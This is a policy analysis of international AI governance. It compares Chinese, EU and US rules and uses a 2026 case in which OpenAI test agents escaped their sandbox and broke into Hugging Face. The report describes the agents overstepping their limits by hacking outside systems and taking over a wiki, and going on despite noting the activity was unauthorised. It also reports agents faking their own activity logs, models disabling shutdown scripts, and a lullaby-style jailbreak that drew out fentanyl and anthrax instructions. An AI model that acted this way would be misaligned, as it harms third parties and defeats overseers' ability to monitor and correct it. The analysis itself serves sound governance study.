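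Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's position even with Xi's. The two governments differ most over institutions, because China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In June, American officials proposed an alternative to UN governance, presenting a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urging governments to cooperate through partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The two governments are closer on limits to AI, since neither has offered any.

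Britain declined to sign in Paris, but its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, has since told the Council that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global safety standards.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at its July 2025 conference in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 12 Asian and 10 African countries. No major Western democracy joined. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

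The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's summary of the agreement does not mention human control or loss of control, although Xi spoke about both in Shanghai the next day. The summary is short and omits much else, but the omission suggests that China expected fairness and access to attract members more than safeguards against loss of control.

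Many governments fear that safety rules will prevent them from getting AI. The foreign minister of Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned the Security Council against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as criticism of American export controls on chips, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. In Shanghai, Xi similarly opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

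The worry that controls could restrict access to AI is reasonable. A hospital in Lahore might run a downloaded model on its own computers because it cannot afford an American service. If governments stopped developers from publishing the weights of capable models, the hospital would lose access to better versions, even though it had done nothing dangerous. A licence that required tests costing millions of dollars could also keep a Pakistani developer out of the market. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team when it tried to defend the company, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

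However, the hospital may be less able than an American bank to defend itself against an agent built on an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Membership of WAICO would not guarantee access either, because China's draft export controls would require a licence before a Chinese company could install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers. The governments of Pakistan and Indonesia would be more likely to accept a safety agreement if it came with access to tested models and help defending against attacks.

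Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum, sees WAICO as a way for China to compete with Washington over global governance and to steer developing countries towards Chinese technology. She thinks it is more attractive than China's earlier attempts at such organisations, which had little success, but she would want to see a broader range of members before calling it a success.

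### The European Union as a bloc

The EU itself signed all four summit texts, as did the member states that took part. At the Global Dialogue, Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, spoke for the EU and all its member states (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

In other forums the EU depends on its members. It has no vote in the General Assembly, and only states can sit on the Security Council. France used its national presidency to convene the September session. In December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, all EU members then on the Security Council, issued a joint statement on AI and security, according to the Stimson Center. Brookings reported that France also brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the G7's 2026 discussions, which covered sharing information about AI incidents.

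The EU is also the only one of the three powers to have put the Bletchley wording in the preamble of a binding law. It could easily sign a global agreement on loss of control, because the AI Act already requires developers to do much of what such an agreement might require. But American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so the EU has little to offer in limits on its own developers. It can offer more through access to its market and its experience of checking companies' risk assessments.

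### What scientists from China and the West have agreed

Scientists have been far more specific than governments. Leading Chinese and Western researchers have signed joint statements about the most dangerous systems at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in October 2023. Participants have included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan from China.

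At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed red lines for AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, take actions that unduly increase its own power, or mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross these lines. In Venice that September, they warned that loss of human control could be catastrophic for all of humanity and asked governments to prepare jointly for emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they said that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control.

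Investigators could check at least part of this by looking at logs to establish whether a model copied itself and whether anyone had approved it, whereas nobody could test a model for "issues of control". The rule on self-improvement is weaker than it looks because the scientists did not specify how much the approving person must understand. If a manager at an AI company approves a plan for models to design their successors, the company has explicit human approval, even if no employee understands the resulting system.

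In 2025, more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a separate Call for AI Red Lines, which urged the UN to set binding thresholds. No government body has adopted either set of limits. The signatories gave up much less by signing than a government would, because they don't have a national industry to restrain or a rival state to distrust.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) involved more institutions but made more modest demands, setting out what scientists should study. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and the EU's AI Office, all in an individual capacity. Two contributors came from the Chinese state think tank CAICT.

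The contributors describe models that undermine human control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing and as early warnings of possible loss of control. They also note that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI inside their companies, so human operators may struggle to understand or verify that oversight. No summit declaration addressed this difficulty. The contributors' priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check oversight delegated to AI.

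A companion report on agents lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles, a distinction that matters when a person can watch an agent but cannot stop it. For each of its ten principles, the report compares official guidance from jurisdictions including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. This comparison could save negotiators some work.

These scientific documents are less independent of one another than they appear. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, led the International AI Safety Report, helped lead the drafting of the EU's code and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Yao, Zhang and Xue also sit on that committee. Similar wording in the four documents therefore partly reflects the views of a small group who often work together. A Chinese or American official who doubts that group's judgement would not treat the documents as four independent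 confirmations.

Some of these scientists can nevertheless influence official rules. Zhou Bowen, another member of the Singapore steering committee, also leads the working group on AI safety at TC260, the Chinese standards committee. A test that the scientists agree on in Singapore could reach Chinese companies through him, and European ones through the AI Office. The list of contributors includes nobody from the US government's testing centre, so an American developer would be more likely to hear of the test from its own researchers.

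## One incident under each set of rules

In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Both companies have described the intrusion in some detail, so it is a good case for comparing what each set of rules would require.

### What happened

Hugging Face gave the first account of the incident in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The disclosure reported that an autonomous AI agent system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials over a weekend. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

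OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were its own, and gave a fuller account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a separate technical report. The company had been testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards and was running the models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and went to Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) had said in July it never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Some agents declined to join in because the activity was unethical, while others noted that it was probably unauthorised but carried on.

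OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, about a week after the break-in, and that the company linked the alarm to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In either version, OpenAI found out days too late to prevent the damage. Outsiders cannot easily tell which version is right. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour, but the groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, according to Mission Local.

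### Whether it was a loss of control

The incident was not a loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because people regained control without extreme cost. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and OpenAI stopped the tests and locked the prototype away. The EU code's definition is less demanding, and the incident met it because nobody was reliably directing these agents for several days. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published two months later, has a note on models that break out of tests and enter real systems, which describes this event almost exactly. California's SB 53 leaves the term undefined.

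OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" showing that "loss-of-control incidents" are now possible, but did not call it one. The attorney general goes further in his complaint, saying OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is hard to interpret because there is no agreement on what counts as losing control.

### Who had to report it

**China.** No Chinese rule required OpenAI to tell Beijing anything, so a Chinese laboratory that had the same accident is a more useful comparison. The framework covers the problem but could not compel a report. The emergency guidelines advise companies that provide AI services, and the victim could easily classify the intrusion as a data security failure. The developer would find it harder to classify, because the category for cyberattacks seems to cover attacks on AI services rather than attacks by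 them. The binding 2023 measures exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. The laboratory would probably tell the regulator anyway, because it needs the same regulator to accept its next chatbot.

**The European Union.** Article 14, on human oversight, would not apply even if it were already in effect, because the test involved no high-risk system. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) confirms that general-purpose models have their own reporting duty under Article 55. The code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the deadline counting from 20 July would have been 25 July. OpenAI may have reported early. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official who said that OpenAI had informed the Commission before going public, though that briefing may not have been a formal report.

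It is less clear that OpenAI had to report at all. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, and the prototype never was. But the EU AI Act's *Recital 115* refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", and the European Commission's (2025) code covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Neither text can create a legal duty that the Act itself lacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement is a better argument for a duty to report. If that model was on the EU market in July, OpenAI had to report any serious incident the model helped to cause, and could hardly have described its part without describing the prototype's.

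A report would not have been an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and uses formal powers if those fail, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Recalling a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use would achieve little, so the relevant powers are to access the model, order OpenAI to reduce the risk, and impose fines.

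No US federal AI law required a report of the incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The article also quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, who said that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law generally punishes people who intend to break in, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

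Federal action came later and under more general powers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports of an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. By then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by its models. The White House accord now commits the company to preventing such intrusions, but it is not legally binding.

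**California.** Three of SB 53's four reporting clauses require an injury or enormous damage. Only the clause on deceiving the developer could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through its conditions in July and found each of them uncertain:

- The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was not yet known whether they had tried to hide this.
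- OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception, so the clause's exclusion for evaluations arguably did not apply. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, but the statute's words favour the narrower reading.
- The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which was the hardest condition to meet because the intrusion hurt nobody and did limited financial damage.

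After Cal OES had said that the incident did not meet the threshold, METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. The finding makes it much easier to argue that the incident involved deception, but the condition about catastrophic risk would still be in dispute.

California sued OpenAI anyway. The attorney general accuses the company of developing models without adequate safeguards and of obstructing his investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both far older than SB 53.

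**The US–China incident channel** did not exist in July. If it had, American officials would have had to decide whether an accident between two American companies was serious enough to mention to Beijing, and they would probably have said nothing. But Hugging Face also hosts Chinese models, and if the agents had altered those, China would have had a direct interest in knowing.

The table shows how the present rules would apply to the July facts.

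| Rules | A loss of control? | Who reports to whom | How fast | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's framework and emergency guidelines (for a Chinese developer) | Yes, close to an example in the framework | Developer advised to notify regulators | No binding deadline | Response measures and probably attention from regulators |
| EU human oversight duty | Not covered | Nobody | None | Nothing |
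| EU code and Article 55 | Yes | Developer to the AI Office, if the Act covers the model | 5 days | Dialogue, then possible orders and fines |
| US federal practice | No legal definition | Voluntary contact with authorities | None | Inquiries under general law |
| California's SB 53 | Undefined | Nobody, according to Cal OES | 15 days if the deception clause applied | Nothing under SB 53, but a suit citing other laws |
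| US–China incident channel | Undefined | One government to the other, at its discretion | "Prompt", according to Bessent | Nothing specified |

### Changing one fact at a time

Article 14 would still be irrelevant if any one of the following facts had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

| Changed fact | China | EU code | US federal | California | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
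| Someone dies | Probably a higher grade, still only guidance | Also a report on the death, within 10 days | Still no AI reporting duty | Report due within 15 days | Little change unless the danger reaches China |
| The developer is Chinese | Chinese regulators have authority over it | No fixed deadline for a company that has not signed | May look like espionage | Same threshold, harder to enforce | China would have to send the warning |
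| The model is open-weight | Nobody can recall the copies | Model is on the market, but a recall misses copies | Outside the pre-release review | Deception clause may not apply | Neither government may know |
| The system is military | Probably outside these civilian rules | Excluded | Weapons directive excludes cyber capabilities | Largely excluded if the federal government uses it lawfully | Unclear which line to use |

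A death would make the most difference in California. A single death caused by a loss of control triggers a report there, and the developer would have 24 hours to alert the authorities if people were still in imminent danger. In the EU, a death would not bring the first report forward, because the code's deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is already shorter than its deadline for reporting a death. A death would make it hard to deny that the incident was serious, but it would still be unclear whether the Act covers an unreleased model.

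If the developer had been Chinese, the days before anyone identified the model would have mattered most. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI system had attacked it, and the attack was not explained until 21 July. With evidence pointing to computers in China, American officials might have treated the accident as an attack by a foreign state for those five days. The Chinese government could have prevented that by calling them, if the laboratory had told it what happened.

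Publishing the model's weights would have made the legal duty in Europe clearer and the remedy weaker. OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt its prototype, but no developer can do that to copies on other people's computers. In California, the only clause that doesn't require injury or damage covers deception of the *developer*. If someone else had downloaded the model and its agents had deceived only that person, the clause would not have applied, and the developer might never have heard of the incident.

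Almost none of these rules would apply to a military system. Neither the Lima statement nor the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, requires an army to tell anyone when its AI agents break into a company by mistake.

### Common ground and gaps

The three governments' answers to the five questions in the opening section are most similar on the means of control. All three want people to be able to intervene when an AI system goes wrong, and accept that the authorities should hear about serious incidents, even where reporting is voluntary.

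OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, but its staff did not know what the agents were doing because the monitors it used on much of its other work were not running on these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress responded to the breach with an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to throttle their models. A switch alone would not have helped in July. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to monitor a system as well as stop it, but it covers only high-risk systems.

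The arrangements differ on who is supposed to control a model. The EU's code makes the developer responsible, while Article 14 relies on someone working for the organisation that uses the system. SB 53 covers evasion of either the developer's or the user's control. In China, the state controls the companies that control the models. The incident channel connects two governments, neither of which runs the models. Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion into its own systems, has no particular role in any of these arrangements.

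Another incident from 2026 shows more clearly the difference between controlling a model and controlling its output. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and made roughly 18,000 posts. If those posts had spread a faked speech by a Chinese leader, the incident could have qualified for the highest grade under China's emergency guidelines. Under SB 53, the content of the posts would not have mattered as long as nobody was hurt. The EU's code falls in between, because it treats large-scale harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but bases its reporting deadlines on the harm that results.

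**Thresholds of harm.** Under the EU's code, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to require a report. SB 53 mostly requires an injury or a billion dollars of damage. China's guidelines grade incidents by several kinds of harm, and the incident channel has no published threshold. OpenAI has asked California to cover incidents in which a model in training or testing acts in a way that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That change would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

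The earlier signs might still have gone unreported. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the company opened a security incident over the damage agents had done to its own infrastructure, fixed what it had found and resumed testing. None of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell a government at either point. Under the EU's code, such near misses are a reason to update the report on a released model, but that does not help when the model is a secret prototype.

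**How binding the rule is.** The Chinese framework describes the incident most accurately, but it is only guidance. Article 55 is binding, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers the main model involved. California's law is also binding, but the state's own officials say the incident did not trigger it. The federal accord and the incident channel both came after the incident and rely on promises. When OpenAI published its account, no regulator had clearly established that it had to, and another developer in the same position could have kept quiet.

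## Do the differences obstruct agreement?

The three governments would classify and report an accident like the one at Hugging Face differently, but they may still be able to agree on some things. Some argue that "safety" means such different things in Beijing and Washington that a joint standard would do harm. Others think the official texts already have enough in common to provide a starting point. Many specialists think the words matter less than rivalry, chip export controls and mistrust. Another view is that vague words help leaders sign a statement but leave officials without clear guidance when they have to report or inspect something. Nearly all the evidence concerns the United States and China.

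### If safety includes censorship

A country that recognises another country's safety test is vouching for that test. China's national standard for generative AI tests, among other things, whether a model handles political questions acceptably. If the United States accepted that test, a Chinese company could sell a censored chatbot in Africa or South-East Asia with apparent American approval. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Asia Society on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes sceptics' fear that working with China on safety "could legitimize content-governance norms the United States opposes".

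Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote that part of the report, spoke in July to people close to China's regulators. They told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities, and concluded that proposals framed around it were "unlikely to gain traction". He thought proposals about hackers and makers of biological or chemical weapons would do better.

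Alex Colville of the China Media Project doubts that Beijing prioritizes safety and advises expecting "China first, not safety first". In late 2025 he tried an old trick on two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max, phrasing a forbidden request as a grandmother's lullaby. Within about five minutes, the models gave accurate instructions for producing fentanyl and anthrax. OpenAI had closed this loophole long before, and it terminated the project's accounts after a single attempt. Colville also quotes an expert commentary published with China's 2025 safety framework, which says that the framework helps to "gain international trust" so that Chinese AI can expand abroad.

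The models' damning test results don't show that China has a different idea of safety. China's own framework lists help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk, so a Chinese regulator would presumably also call those answers dangerous. Both governments share this concern, and a joint test for help with weapons would have exposed the failure without needing any questions about Chinese politics. The censorship argument is therefore a strong objection to a general certificate of "AI safety" but a weak one to a test for a single named danger. Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about China's motives but "wrong about consequence", because what matters is whether an arrangement is better than none.

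His observation about loss of control also soon became outdated. Paul Triolo, writing in the same report, called Xi Jinping's remarks on safety in Shanghai "groundbreaking" and repeated a leading safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me". Two months later, version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework described models that disable their own shutdown scripts. Chinese diplomats had raised the subject long before. In a 2023 speech to the Security Council, included in MIRI's collection of official statements, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted people to be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". Graylin may still be right that the companies generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules.

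### Enough common ground to begin

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes the most systematic case for common ground. It draws on 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and technical reports on models. It leaves out international declarations to focus on what each side says to audiences at home.

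Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line and extracted every passage that dealt with a risk or a way of governing AI, 430 in all. Two of them then independently graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, and "moderate" meant that some of it overlapped but there were important differences.

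| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
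| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Some of the differences in the "moderate" row are wide. Chinese and American documents both mention chemical dangers, for example. In the American documents, the concern is whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon than it would be with the internet alone. The Chinese state think tank CAICT put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. A tester following CAICT's scheme would check whether the chatbot says something forbidden, while an American tester would need a chemist to judge whether the answer helps someone build a weapon.

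Loss of control falls within "dangerous capabilities". Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade oversight, but the American documents discussed the subject far more. That finding is now badly out of date, because the American evidence relied heavily on President Biden's revoked executive order and the researchers gathered their documents before China published its first safety framework. By late 2026, the Chinese framework covered loss of control in more detail than any American federal policy in force.

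This study seems to contradict Guo and Zhang because the two teams asked different questions. Guo and Zhang's word counts reflected how each state organises its rules. Siddiqui and colleagues asked whether each side worries about a given problem, so two governments could score well even if they handled it through unrelated agencies. Their method would be more useful to a diplomat looking for a topic than Guo and Zhang's, which would better help a lawyer draft a clause.

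Several specialists have proposed agendas for cooperation based on the common ground. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, proposes that technical experts meet regularly to compare how they test for a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions, and the talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to restrict open-source AI.

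Xiao proposes a broader agenda covering misuse, malfunctions and effects on society. The two governments could address misuse by agreeing on types of critical infrastructure to protect and drawing up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. A joint working group could address malfunctions by comparing tests, incident reports and ways of classifying risk. Xiao considers effects on society, such as harm to children and lost jobs, the least politically sensitive of the three.

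Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. According to AI Safety in China, her first principle for cooperation is reciprocity, and the exchanges she wants include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). All three agendas include comparing tests. An analysis from Fudan University, citing the Wall Street Journal, listed loss of control among three risks that the governments were considering before the May summit.

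Some of the common ground is too general to be useful. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, which favours talks, says that experts in China and the United States share a "very general understanding" of harmful uses and sensible countermeasures. No government wants unreliable AI, so strong overlap on reliability is little evidence that two governments would accept the same test for it. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the topics with the most overlap are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

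### Chips, mistrust and weak agencies

One view is that arguments about definitions result mostly from rivalry. Even if American and Chinese officials agreed on the meaning of every term in this debate, the United States would still restrict China's access to advanced chips, each government would still suspect the other of cheating, and neither would have an agency able to carry out a serious agreement.

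Chip export controls are the most obvious obstacle. They began under President Trump in 2020, and his successor expanded them four times. The people Graylin met in Shanghai complained about export controls and blacklists more than about tariffs, and most often asked for Chinese companies to be taken off the blacklists. Several argued that the controls make AI less safe, because a laboratory short of chips will skimp on testing. That argument serves their interests, but the mechanism is plausible, since safety testers and product teams need the same chips. Supporters reply that the controls are meant to slow China's laboratories, and that Chinese chips remain about two generations behind.

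Both governments have so far kept chip controls out of their talks. The controls were not on the agenda in New York in September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Wang Zhiyuan, a Chinese technology commentator, says the Chinese delegation came even though three American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models less than two weeks earlier. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter chip controls, thinks they need not rule out cooperation on safety.

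Mistrust is harder to exclude from talks. The Chinese people Graylin spoke to were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. Xiao describes a series of security accusations: Washington restricted Chinese humanoid robots, a Chinese government database reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. She considers the obstacles to cooperation "less technical than political" and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before talks.

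A less familiar obstacle is how governments divide expertise and authority among their agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in China and the United States, where the people who can test a model are not the people who can make decisions. If the two delegations agreed to test new models for the ability to attack power grids, the US government's testing centre could run the test but could not delay a release. The National Security Agency has more power, but as an intelligence agency it is an awkward partner for Chinese officials. China's foreign ministry could sign the agreement, but it has no testers of its own and cannot give orders to the relevant ministries. The nearest Chinese counterpart to the American centre is a network of institutes that does not itself test models.

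The White House pushed out the American centre's new head four days after he started in April 2026, because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The Asia Society analysis, which predates the September summit, warned that an endorsement by leaders without working agencies behind it "produces a channel, not a process", which is a fair description of the incident channel so far.

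An agreement on AI would also be hard to verify. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a data centre used to train a forbidden model looks from outside much like one used to answer customers' questions. An inspector would need company records, or access to the machines or to the model, and a company could still copy the model to another building while the inspector was reading the log. Each government would also worry that the inspector was there to copy the model. Russia has made a similar objection about nuclear warheads. *The P5 Process* (Hoell, 2019), a study for the European Leadership Network, quotes a Russian official who said that nobody could cooperate on verifying disarmament without revealing sensitive technology.

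*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments that believe they are in a race drop rules at home, and international coordination shrinks to "toothless declarations of principle". Better definitions would not help, because a government that expects to lose by slowing down will not sign a precise text.

Rivalry does not always prevent agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear detonations, and in 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for warships and aircraft operating close to each other. Graylin points out that both parties to the agreement expected to remain adversaries. Rivalry also cannot explain why Washington and Beijing could agree to set up an incident channel but not define an incident, since they were equally rivals in both cases. Some mistrust comes from how requests are worded. Chinese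 researchers say that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system. The Asia Society analysis notes that in Washington this can sound like a request for American technology.

### What the nuclear glossary achieved

Vague wording made the Bletchley and Lima texts easy for leaders to accept. It does no harm until an engineer has to decide whether to wake an official at night, or an inspector has to decide whether a laboratory has broken the rules. If vagueness is the problem, governments should define their terms before anyone has to make such decisions.

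The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States), known as the P5, have tried this with nuclear weapons. At their first conference, in London in 2009, they decided to produce a glossary. Its purpose, according to a P5 statement reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), was to make their consultations more efficient. They had a model in a Chinese–English glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms, which American and Chinese scientists published in 2008, according to the US National Academies.

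China led the working group, which met in 2012, 2013 and 2014. *A path paved with thorns* (Luo, 2020) reports that the resulting glossary, presented in 2015, had 227 terms in five languages. It disappointed many other countries. Hoell reports that the group could not settle some definitions in time and borrowed others from existing sources, including the glossaries of the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). As the deadline approached, the five states began calling the work "phase one". Formal conferences stopped in 2017 and 2018, and the P5 (2021) submitted a second edition on the last day of 2021, twelve years after deciding to write the first.

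Luo Xi, a researcher at the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, thinks the effort was worthwhile because it built trust and reduced misunderstandings. Officials from several of the five told Hoell that the most useful part was the terms they could not agree on, since these showed how the others thought. When he asked for examples of the national positions on any disputed term, none of them could give one because it had been too long since the last meeting.

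There is little evidence that the glossary changed anything else. The five states made little progress on verifying disarmament. BASIC (2018), a British think tank, notes that at the 2009 conference France, Britain and the United States agreed to respond jointly to nuclear weapons accidents, but China and Russia did not feel able to join. China and Russia later dismissed the subject as futile, saying their own arsenals were safe. A government could likewise dismiss talks on AI accidents by saying its own laboratories were safe, even if both sides had defined "accident" well.

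One expert from a P5 country told Hoell that China seemed to treat its leadership of the glossary as proof that it was a responsible nuclear power, at a time when it had little interest in arms control. The expert was guessing at China's motive from outside, but any government can use a glossary this way, because diplomats can work on one without committing their governments to anything.

The nuclear glossary is evidence against writing an AI dictionary first and hoping that agreements will follow. It is weaker evidence against defining terms at all, because its drafters largely avoided the difficult ones. They lost nothing by leaving out contested terms, since no duty depended on the glossary. If two governments had to warn each other of an "incident" within two days, their officials would have to argue about that word until they had a usable definition. An AI glossary would probably turn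 out like the nuclear one, with governments agreeing quickly on "training data" but not on "control".

### The record from 2024 to 2026

Each of these explanations predicts something different about the talks, so the last three years offer a rough test.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Different meanings block agreement | Talks fail over censorship or loss of control | In Geneva the main quarrel was over export controls, and China has since raised loss of control itself |
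| There is enough common ground | Officials start to exchange test methods and incident reports | Bessent expected an exchange on testing in November, but there is no public sign of one |
| Rivalry matters more than words | Talks stop when relations worsen or chip controls tighten | Talks lapsed for two years and revived around summits, but survived new chip controls |
| Vague words fail in use | Leaders agree quickly, and the details stay open | This fits Lima, the channel and Shenzhen, but no known incident has yet tested the channel |

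The weakest explanation is that different meanings of control block agreement, since Xi now raises loss of control more readily than the American president does. The censorship argument also fails to explain why the United States and the EU have no binding agreement on loss of control, although neither makes chatbots pass a test of political content. If China's politics were the main obstacle, Washington and Brussels should have reached an agreement with each other by now.

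Common ground gives officials something to discuss, but it doesn't explain why they have done so little with it. The proposals by Xiao, Cai and Brookings are sensible, and nothing in the official texts prevents them. Bessent even said the new dialogue had a similar purpose, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The talks lapsed and revived with the wider relationship, so rivalry explains their timing well. But chip controls have been less of an obstacle than either side makes them sound, and the new controls in November did not stop the Shenzhen summit.

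The record best fits the view that vague words help governments sign agreements but fail when the agreements are put into practice, although that view's predictions are also the easiest to meet. A channel may be unfinished because a word is undefined or because two bureaucracies have not appointed anyone, and outsiders cannot yet tell which. A precise definition can also leave a government as uninformed as a vague one if its threshold is in the wrong place. California's law defines a reportable incident in detail, and officials still decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify.

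### How much each agreement needs to define

The possible agreements differ considerably in how much the two sides would have to define in the same way and in how one side could check on the other. Agreements that need more shared definitions also tend to be harder to check.

| Agreement | What both sides must define alike | How one could check on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Who answers, and in what language | Test calls |
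| Incident notices | Which events count, how soon to report them and what to say | Reports from victims, researchers and the press |
| Common tests | The danger, the task, the conditions and the pass mark | Repeating the test on the same model |
| Limits on development | What is limited, how to measure it, the exceptions and what counts as a breach | Inspecting laboratories and data centres |

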